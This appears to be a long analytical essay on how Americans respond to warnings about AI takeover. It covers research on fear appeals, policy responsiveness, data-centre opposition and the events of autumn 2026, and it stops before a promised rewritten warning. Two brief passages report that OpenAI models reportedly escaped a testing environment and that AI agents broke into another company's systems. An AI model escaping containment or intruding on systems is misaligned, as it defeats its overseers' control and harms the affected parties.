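Fear can make people give up even when they stay fairly well. Matthew Billet, a psychologist now at the University of California, Irvine, and three colleagues studied this by asking 1,409 Americans what they believed about the end of the world. Nearly one in three thought it would come within their lifetimes. The researchers deliberately included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, so the share may be different for the whole country.

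Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team measured five separate beliefs. They then randomly assigned each person to read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The last kind included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a huge part of the national budget or imposing martial law. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now?* describe the results:

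| Belief about the end of the world | What went with it |
|---|---|
| It will come soon | Saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risks as more severe |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
| I have some influence over it | More willing to accept drastic steps by government |
| It will be a good thing in the end | Tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme action |

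In this sample, resignation was linked to the belief that God is in charge of the end of the world, not to the belief that the end is near. This contradicts the common idea that people who expect the end stop caring about the future. The result in the last row puzzled the researchers, since someone who looks forward to the end has little reason to prevent it.

Warnings about AI takeover describe an end that is near and that humans will cause, so Billet's results suggest that people who believe them will want governments to act. But Billet's team randomly assigned only the risk each person read about, not their beliefs. Even after the team adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking, another factor could make people both expect the end and favour drastic measures. Telling a pollster that you would accept martial law is also much easier than going to a meeting. Some people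 could reasonably count support for martial law as a harm.

Fiske found a similar division among the few Americans who acted on the threat of nuclear war in the 1980s. Anti-nuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that nobody could prevent a war but that they themselves might survive it. Both groups thought about nuclear war a great deal. In some studies, the activists were more anxious and angrier than other people but less hopeless. Their belief that they could do something may have led them to campaign, or they may have picked it up from other campaigners.

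## Whether public awareness changes how AI is governed

The anti-nuclear activists who thought citizens could prevent a war assumed that governments respond to public pressure. MIRI, PauseAI and other groups that warn about AI takeover assume the same. Political scientists have tested this assumption for decades on ordinary issues such as taxes and health care, and they still disagree about whether it is true.

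### How often governments follow the public

Studies that Matsusaka (2025) cites found that American policies match what the majority wants only about half the time, which is no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. In his own study, legislators voted with the majority 66% of the time.

Even a perfect match between public opinion and policy wouldn't prove that the public had influence, since politicians might want the same things as voters for their own reasons. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate influence from coincidence. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, worked out where the main interest groups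 stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

Gilens and Page then put all three influences into one statistical model. The coefficient was 0.76 for the wishes of the affluent and 0.03, practically zero, for those of average citizens. If that is right, Dana could learn everything about AI takeover without affecting the law, unless richer people happened to agree with her.

In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) doubted that the model could support this conclusion. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group is influencing policy. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors in the surveys. Bashir tested how much this mattered by creating artificial data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. In more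 than a fifth of his trials, the method still estimated average citizens' influence at about zero. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often.

Gilens and Page published a reply, and the argument has continued for more than a decade. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns, 2026) is the newest criticism. Enns thinks the data can't show which income group politicians listen to, so he treated the public as a single group. The more people favoured a change, the more likely it was to happen, even after he allowed for the positions of business and other interest groups. The public's estimated effect was slightly larger than that of business, though the difference could be due to chance.

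Enns makes the stronger argument about average citizens, but his result is less reassuring for people who want to restrain AI companies. The "affluent" in these data are families earning about $155,000 a year in 2022 dollars, such as two schoolteachers in California. The data don't cover billionaires, who Enns thinks may have far more influence than anyone at the 90th percentile of income.

Pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so a study that starts from survey questions may overlook the many government decisions that get little public attention. *Democracy's Denominator* instead starts from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and reports little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them.

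In Bashir's figures, changes that at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured happened 47% of the time, while changes that neither middle-income nor affluent Americans favoured happened 23% of the time. Overwhelming support thus went with about twice the chance of success, but changes with that support still failed more often than not. Because most proposals fail anyway, stopping something is easier than getting a new law passed. Campaigners who want Congress to restrict superintelligence therefore have a harder task than people who want their town to refuse a data centre.

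### Why attention matters, and why it fades

A voter can easily support tougher rules for AI without basing her vote on them. If her representative knows that she wants those rules but will vote on grocery prices, he can ignore her view on AI without losing her vote. Ignoring it becomes risky if AI becomes the issue she votes on.

Research on American states fits this. According to *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, state policy is more likely to match public opinion on issues that people pay attention to. On seven questions about health care and immigration, states were also more likely to bring their policies into line with majority opinion when the majority was large. Some of the causation may run the other way, since an issue often gets attention because politicians are already fighting over it.

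Attention seldom lasts, however. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" that he thought most big domestic problems in America go through:

1. Experts are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that someone can soon solve the problem.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
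4. Some get discouraged, some get bored, and some push the subject out of their minds because it frightens them.
5. Another issue takes over. The old one revives now and then, and the agencies and programmes that governments created for it usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffered from it, its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not exciting in itself. AI takeover fits the first two conditions well, because nobody has suffered from one and AI companies and their customers benefit from the technology. The idea of a takeover is exciting, but television can't film one night after night, the way it filmed the riots of the 1960s. But new incidents involving AI agents may keep reviving interest.

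Downs relied on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood checked whether government activity rises and falls in this way (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. For the environment, they found none before the 1960s, 11 in that decade, and 22 between 1970 and mid-1982. Across policy areas, activity peaked during or just after the height of public concern.

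The activity didn't fall back to its starting level. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, including welfare and transport, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. This is encouraging for campaigners who fear that people will soon tire of AI, because a law or an inspectorate created this year could still be working after people stop talking about superintelligence. But a new office may achieve nothing, and the count can't show that public attention caused the activity. Defence, for example, peaked in the 1940s because of a world war, which would have created new military offices regardless of public attention.

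### The campaign against nuclear tests

Even after sixty years, it can be hard to tell whether public pressure changed a policy. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died that September. People in many countries learned that fallout from such tests contained strontium-90, which the body stores in bone as it does calcium, and that children were drinking it in their milk.

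In 1957, American campaigners founded SANE to end nuclear testing. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in January 1958, and by the end of that year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961. That November, tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a day to protest. In August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

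Historians disagree about how much of this the campaigners achieved. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives them much of the credit, arguing that public pressure pushed governments into restraint they would not have chosen. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) focuses mainly on bargaining between the great powers and treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement that also kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

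The timing fits Trachtenberg's kind of explanation better. When the treaty was signed in 1963, people had been protesting for six years, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev themselves only ten months before. Khrushchev also didn't have to win elections. Public pressure doesn't obviously explain why the treaty allowed underground tests, either. These tests spread little fallout, but the treaty allowed them largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them.

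The clearest sign that the public mattered came after the signing, when Kennedy feared that the Senate would reject the treaty and encouraged Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to help organise a campaign for it. Kennedy already wanted the treaty, but he evidently thought he needed voters' support to get it through. This is good evidence that an aware public can help a willing leader, but much weaker evidence that it can force an unwilling one to act.

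The treaty ended most of the fallout people had feared, but not the arms race. The United States alone carried out hundreds more tests underground. Public interest still collapsed, and the historian Paul Boyer called his article on the years after 1963 "From Activism to Apathy". Downs would have expected the apathy. The treaty itself lasted, which is consistent with Peters and Hogwood's findings.

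The danger that moved parents most was poison in their children's milk, which suggests that AI campaigners should open with a harm people can picture. But a law that removed only that harm also removed much of the pressure for further action, and MIRI fears a weak AI law would do the same.

### Support for rules and votes on other things

About two-thirds of Americans think their government has done too little to regulate AI, ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports. The figure comes from a University of Pennsylvania Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the government had done too little.

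The article says that Democrats and Republicans hold this view "in roughly equal measure", which overstates the agreement. 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held it. A majority in both parties is unusual in American politics, but with a gap of 24 points, the issue could easily become a partisan fight.

Yet very few Americans voted on AI in the midterm elections of November 2026. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) collects several polls on the question. Cato is a think tank that opposes broad regulation of AI, so it has a reason to stress how little voters cared. The numbers come from other organisations, however, and they produce very different impressions depending on the question:

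| What people said | Who was asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Adult citizens, Annenberg, February–March 2026 | About two-thirds |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | Voters in Texas, Ohio and Mississippi, in Cato Institute | 57%, 55%, 53% |
| AI and data centres are the most important issue in my vote for Congress | The electorate, New York Times and Siena, October 2026, in Cato Institute | Below 1% |

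The figures of over 50% are well below those for some other issues that voters called a major factor. About nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and roughly as many said it of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026) exit polls. Voters can name any number of major factors, but when Gallup had them rank 11 issues, AI and data centres came tenth, ahead of only climate change. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

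One reason for the gap between support and votes is that people can want more regulation without giving anything up. Another is that voters who cared about AI may not have known which party to choose. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump on AI regulation, 24% thought the two would have done about the same, compared with only 7% on immigration. If both candidates offer the same thing on AI, even a very worried voter can't choose between them on that issue.

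A share below 1% can still matter in a close race. If 200,000 people vote in a congressional district and 0.5% of them choose on AI alone, that is 1,000 votes, and candidates sometimes lose by fewer. But these voters would have to want roughly the same thing. The question also combined AI with data centres, so some of them were probably thinking about their electricity bills.

### What the fight over data centres achieved

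Opposition to data centres is the best recent example of the American public changing what happens to AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this opposition grew from about a third of the public to a majority in February and March 2026. A later poll found that 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates. In the first three months of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

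Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in November, according to The News International's *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy* (2026). Opponents of data centres won the great majority, although Cato points out that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio. Some candidates who campaigned on the issue also won, including Sherrod Brown, who took a Senate seat in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But data centres may not have decided his race, since Democrats did well nearly everywhere.

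These opponents had several advantages that people worried about AI takeover lack. They objected to a specific building, and they could see whether they had won. A town council could refuse permission without a new national law. They didn't need to agree on how likely a takeover is, or to believe in one at all.

It is unclear whether successful local campaigns against data centres make an AI takeover any less likely. Companies need enormous computing power to train advanced models, so a shortage of data centres could slow them down. But they can also build abroad. Cato notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

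### The autumn of 2026

AI researchers put pressure on the American government before most of the public was paying attention. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Shortly before the letter, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment.

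On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within days his post had more than 100 million views, according to Lichtenberg. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post got 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about a million in two days. View counts don't measure how many people understood Coxon, but he reached a far larger audience than Leike or Sharma had with much the same message.

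Besides Evan Hubinger, two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Newspaper readers who had never heard of Coxon could now see that people still working at the company agreed with him.

Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

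On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it moved, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to take the first step by itself, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. But Donald Trump rejected guardrails for AI, writing that the only one the country needed was a strong and smart president.

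On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but no court can enforce it.

Over three weeks, the public uproar coincided with new promises from companies and new language from politicians, but no new national law. A supporter of public warnings could say the accord shows that a president who had just dismissed guardrails felt he had to be seen doing something. A critic could answer that politicians use such accords to calm voters without restraining anyone, as Anton Leicht warned they would. The critic's reading looks stronger for now, because companies can ignore a voluntary accord once the public has lost interest. The accord will have done more than its critics expect if outside auditors publish findings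 that embarrass a signatory.

### What would have happened anyway?

Public attention was only one of several pressures on governments and companies in 2026. AI agents had also broken into another company's systems. More than a thousand insiders had asked for a slower pace before Coxon posted anything, and Amodei's essay took up the same idea. He might have written it in September even if Coxon had left quietly.

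Leike, Sharma and Coxon made similar complaints when they resigned, and Coxon, who got far more attention, also got a response from both American parties. This suggests that attention mattered, but the comparison is rough because the resignations differed in other ways too. Hardly anyone was fighting data centres when Leike left, but by September politicians had seen voters turn against data centres. Hubinger's public estimate also gave journalists a number and a senior name to cite. Any of these differences could have moved Cruz, and some probably helped the post spread.

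Lichtenberg discusses a less flattering reason for the post's success, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*. People find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right. An audience that grew by repetition may also shrink quickly when people start repeating something else.

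Polls could help isolate the effect of Coxon's post if someone had asked the same people the same questions just before and just after it. YouGov reported in September 2026 that concern had risen among liberals, but its comparison began in 2023. Three years of chatbots, layoffs and data centres could have caused the rise even without the post.

State laws are a better test of whether governments act only when the public is alarmed about a takeover. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state had settled the law's contents months before Coxon resigned. This shows that lawmakers can pass at least moderate rules on dangerous AI while voters rank takeover near the bottom of their priorities, which counts against the strong claim that governments will adopt no good policy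 until the public is aware of the risk.

Public awareness made New York's AI law safer to support, because legislators knew that most voters wanted AI regulated, even if few would vote on the issue. But the law's requirement to publish a safety plan is very different from the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. A measure that would cost powerful companies many billions of dollars probably needs far more public pressure than one that makes them file reports, though this is untested because nobody has passed such a measure.

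The next test will come in Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Cato expects the parties to agree on narrower matters, such as chatbots and children, and the states to do more of the rest. State legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions. If Downs is right, supporters of stricter rules have limited time before voters lose interest, and the White House may oppose them for much of that time.

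### Could a few informed citizens stand in for everyone?

If elections depend on grocery prices, a government could instead ask a small group of ordinary people to study AI properly. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose the members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the country in such traits as age, sex and region. The members hear from and question experts who disagree with each other, talk in small groups with a trained moderator, and vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, except that organisers survey the participants before and after the discussion to measure how learning and talking changed their minds.

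The best-known success is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, in which 99 citizens and a judge who chaired the meetings considered several questions from 2016 to 2018, including the country's near-total ban on abortion. Politicians had avoided the subject for decades. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reasons, a more liberal position than most politicians had expected. The government held a referendum the following year, and 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution.

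In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab also tried the method on AI, running a deliberative poll for Meta with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to AI. The poll shows that people without technical training can discuss AI and reach usable conclusions. It does not show what they would think of a takeover, because Meta had asked about chatbots. By Dahl's standard, it is a serious weakness that Meta chose the topic when its own products were under discussion.

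Briefing an assembly of 100 people on AI takeover would distress far fewer people than a public warning. If 2% of people react with serious distress, as the earlier calculation assumed, the briefing would distress about two people instead of two million. Organisers could also tell people the subject beforehand, let them refuse, and have someone on hand to talk to. Most people in the Alzheimer's trials coped well with bad news under similar conditions.

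An assembly would also give better answers than a poll on questions of value. If a pollster phoned Dana and asked whether a chance to cure cancer is worth a 2% chance of extinction, she would have a few seconds to reply. After four weekends in an assembly, she would have heard why researchers disagree about the 2%, how slower AI development might harm sick people, and what a retired miner and a nurse with two children thought. She might still give the same answer, but she would be able to explain her reasons.

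The assembly would lack power. A government that dislikes its recommendations can do nothing and face no consequences if nobody else has heard of them. In Ireland, the public, not the assembly members, changed the constitution, after months of argument about a subject everyone understood. If Congress had promised to vote on the assembly's advice by a fixed date, the assembly would depend less on public attention, but legislators would still have to decide how to vote, and most would start by asking what their constituents wanted.

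## How to warn people without needless distress

Most people will learn about AI takeover from a headline or post they read in less than a minute, rather than over four weekends at a moderated citizens' assembly. The way it is written affects whether they then call a politician, forget about it or lie awake. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly on subjects such as smoking, cancer and HIV, and some of what they learned applies to AI.

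### What a reader does with a warning

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why fear appeals fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied it to public warnings about hazards such as radiation. On her account, a reader goes through these steps:

1. She judges the threat. How bad would it be, and how likely is it to happen to her? If the danger seems slight or seems to concern other people, she stops here and does nothing.
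2. If she feels threatened, she judges efficacy. Would the recommended response work (*response efficacy*), and could she carry it out (*self-efficacy*)? If the message doesn't tell her, she relies on what she already believes.
3. If she thinks she can avert the danger, she tries to. Witte calls this *danger control*.
4. If she thinks she can't, she tries to get rid of the fear instead. She avoids the subject, denies the danger or decides that somebody is manipulating her. Witte calls this *fear control*.

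A woman who learns that she is at risk of skin cancer and believes sunscreen works will wear it next time she goes to the beach. If she believes it is already too late, she will try not to think about skin cancer and won't wear sunscreen.

Witte uses the term *critical point* for the level of threat at which a reader stops dealing with the danger and starts dealing with her fear. A more frightening message produces more action below that point and more denial above it. The same gruesome detail can therefore lead one reader to act and another to stop reading.

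A message can also fail because it isn't frightening enough. In 1988, American officials asked 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because most thought their own homes were safe. A warning about AI takeover would probably fail in the same way if it were so gentle that nobody took the threat seriously.

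Dana reads a news report that an Anthropic researcher sees a 10% chance of human extinction. The report includes no advice on what to do, so she falls back on her existing belief that a bookkeeper can't influence AI companies. Witte's model predicts that she will scroll past the report or decide that Anthropic is advertising.

Witte's model doesn't predict what happened to the content writer who spent a month looking up other people's p(doom). She neither acted on the danger nor avoided it. Witte built the model to explain whether messages persuade, so a warning could succeed by its standards and still make people lose a lot of sleep.

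### How well fear works

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a group that saw a frightening message with a group that saw a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The results are given as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. The last column of this table converts *d* into a share of people, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A share of 50% would mean no effect.

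| What Tannenbaum and colleagues compared | Average *d* | Share of the first group above the typical person in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal with milder message or none | 0.29 | 61% |
| The same, when the fear appeal included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 67% |
| The same, when it didn't | 0.21 | 58% |
| The same, when it asked for a single action | 0.43 | 67% |
| The same, when it asked for a repeated action | 0.21 | 58% |
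| High fear with moderate fear | −0.05 | 48% |
| How afraid people felt after a fear appeal or a milder message | 1.00 | 84% |

Fear appeals work, but not very well. They raised fear far more than they changed attitudes or behaviour, although only 71 of the 248 samples measured fear. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no additional effect on average, which gives campaigners little reason to do it, although this result comes from only 21 samples whose findings varied a lot.

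Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, psychologists in the Netherlands, are more sceptical. *Threatening communication* (2013) analysed only the six experiments they found that varied both threat and efficacy (whether people feel able to respond) and measured what people actually did. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only if efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only if the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages without first testing that they produce high efficacy.

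Sources disagree about messages that threaten without offering a remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that these messages have a small positive effect and never backfire on average. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to Witte's theory, says that they can backfire. In one experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, frightening messages about HIV had an effect of 0.76 when they said that condoms prevent infection, and −0.19 when they said that infection is possible even with a condom. Each figure came from only 30 people, but a larger experiment by Wong and Cappella found a similar gap, with an effect of 0.81 for high-efficacy messages and −0.01 for low-efficacy ones.

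Part of the disagreement may come from what readers already know. Smokers know that quitting would protect their lungs, so a frightening picture of a tumour can work without an efficacy statement. But few people know what would protect them from an AI takeover. Peters and colleagues' advice is therefore the safer guide for warnings about AI, even if Tannenbaum and colleagues are right about fear appeals in general.

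The dispute continued in 2018, when Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the research does not support any positive effects of fear appeals. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Dolores Albarracín had also worked on the 2015 analysis, so the dispute was largely between the same two teams. There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, but only one had measured whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal in that study made no difference.

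Both teams agree that efficacy information helps. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) used 158 comparisons to examine whether it matters more to tell people that a recommended action works or that they can take it. Fear appeals that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action, or that it was easy, made no clear difference. But only one of the studies varied the two kinds of information separately, so the finding rests mostly on comparisons between different studies.

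### Why AI takeover is a hard case

Individuals have no protection against AI takeover comparable to sunscreen for skin cancer. Any remedy needs governments and companies to act, its benefits may be years away, and experts don't agree on what would work. Telling people that an action will protect them seems to help a fear appeal most, but campaigners can't honestly say that about AI.

Witte sorts hazards by how much people dread them and how little they understand them. Nuclear reactor accidents are much dreaded and poorly understood, and she expects people who fear them to feel very threatened and unable to respond. AI takeover surely belongs in the same group. She also lists angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of managing fear, along with denial and avoidance. That seems wrong for a danger that only governments can reduce, because protest may be one of the few useful things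 an ordinary person can do. For such dangers, Dana has to judge whether enough people acting together could make a difference and whether her own part would count.

Research on frightening messages about shared problems is discouraging. Bigsby and Albarracín compared messages on ten topics and found the smallest effect for the environment and society (0.06) and the largest for cancer (0.55). Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for the environment and society, but they also counted changes in attitude. These messages may therefore change what people think more than what they do, though each figure rests on only 11 to 13 comparisons.

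An experiment on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries points the same way. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise. A gloomy account of what climate change would do raised people's willingness to share information about climate change by about 12%, the largest increase of any tested. Participants could also do a tedious number-spotting task to have the researchers pay for real trees, and those who had read the gloomy account did less of it than the control group.

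Despair may explain the drop in tree planting, but several of the other exercises also reduced it, including some that weren't gloomy. Some participants may have been tired after reading and answering questions. Even so, the experiment shows that the message people most want to share isn't necessarily the one that gets them to act. An alarming post about AI could reach a hundred million people partly because sharing it is the easiest response.

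A campaigner can't promise that a phone call to Congress will prevent a takeover, but she can still explain how to make the call and what to ask for. Asking for a single call may work better than asking for years of activism, since fear appeals for a single action had about twice the average effect of those for a repeated one. However, the single actions were mostly ones like vaccination, which protects the person who gets it, so the finding may not apply to calling Congress.

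### Thoughts of death and fear of panic

Some campaigners avoid talking about extinction because they think people push away thoughts of death. According to a related psychological theory, *terror management*, reminders of death lead people to defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students who had just written about their own deaths more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, failed to reproduce the result with more than 1,500 participants at 17 laboratories.

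One theory predicts that mentioning death will weaken a fear appeal that asks people to give up something they are proud of, such as fast driving. When Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this, the average effect was −0.11 for messages with the word "death" and 0.48 for those without it. But there were only 18 samples of the first kind and six of the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers counted the prediction as unsupported. Across all kinds of request, messages that mentioned death still had a positive effect more than two weeks later.

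The evidence gives campaigners no good reason to hide the fact that a takeover could kill people, although people sometimes avoid frightening subjects, as Witte's model predicts. The evidence for leaving out pictures of this happening is somewhat stronger.

Officials worry that a frank warning will cause panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for half a century, found that people in danger seldom flee without regard for others. They are more likely to help strangers, or to leave too late because they can't believe what is happening. Hotline operators also expected a panic after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, but there wasn't one.

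Officials who try to prevent panic can end up giving people information that few of them want. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European governments assured their citizens that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll cited by Witte, only 11% of people living near two French nuclear power stations wanted to know about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

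Warnings may still do harm. People can't flee a takeover that hasn't happened, so warnings are more likely to cause months of bad sleep than mass panic. A journalist looking for panic would miss that harm.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

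Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what the audience thought before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew little about the subject moved most:

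| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

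The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median before the talk was five times the median in the newest survey of AI researchers, although that survey didn't ask researchers to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Half of the audience didn't complete both surveys, and those who left early may have been the least convinced or the most upset. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The speaker and his interviewer wrote the paper, so an independent team should repeat the study.

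Even with these flaws, it is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change what newcomers believe. It is less clear whether they understood the subject better. People who had heard only a little about it became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but learning how widely researchers disagree might reasonably make a newcomer less sure of any estimate.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask people how they felt or contact them again later, so we don't know whether the newcomers who now saw a greater chance of extinction were distressed afterwards. Other recent experiments with messages about AI leave much the same gap. Hoes and Gilardi asked readers to judge harms, Clearer Thinking asked about concern, Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages were most compelling, and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, but someone could score high on all of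 these measures without being distressed.

### "What are we supposed to do about it?"

Two days after Jacob Coxon posted that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the post was more likely to create anxiety than change. Coxon proposed no law, named no project to shut down and published no documents. One of Forlini's friends, an arts reporter, asked her group chat what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. Forlini thought everyone should be asking this question, but Coxon's post didn't answer it.

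This complaint predates Coxon. After AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, a professor of AI wrote in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that the statement left readers generally alarmed, with nothing they could do. He wanted the signatories to explain how extinction might happen.

Forlini's criticism fits Witte's model well. A post that tells millions of people they may die and gives them nothing to do creates the combination of high threat and low efficacy that Witte warns against. Still, people don't have to know how to prevent a danger before they warn others about it. Coxon's post also got a response from politicians within days, so it may have done more good than a careful list of proposals that nobody read. Journalists who repeated his claim could have added what readers could do about it.

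Effective Altruism Forum user tcelferact suggests a test for anyone writing about AI and extinction: "what action am I asking readers to take as a result of this information". The user found titles such as "We're All Gonna Die" so upsetting that they visited the forum less. Yudkowsky's article in Time was harrowing but passed the test because it told readers which policies to support. People who replied to the post agreed that writers should choose truth over comfort when the two conflict.

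One commenter thought writers should try to make readers angry, because despair makes people passive. Anger may get more people to a protest. But the commenter admitted that it can also cloud judgement and lead to violence, which is a serious drawback after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

### A warning, rewritten

Here is an invented post of the alarming kind:

> The people building AI believe it could kill us all by 2030, and they won't stop. Your kids may never grow up. Share this before it's too late.

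And here is a version for American readers that tries to inform them without frightening them more than the facts do:

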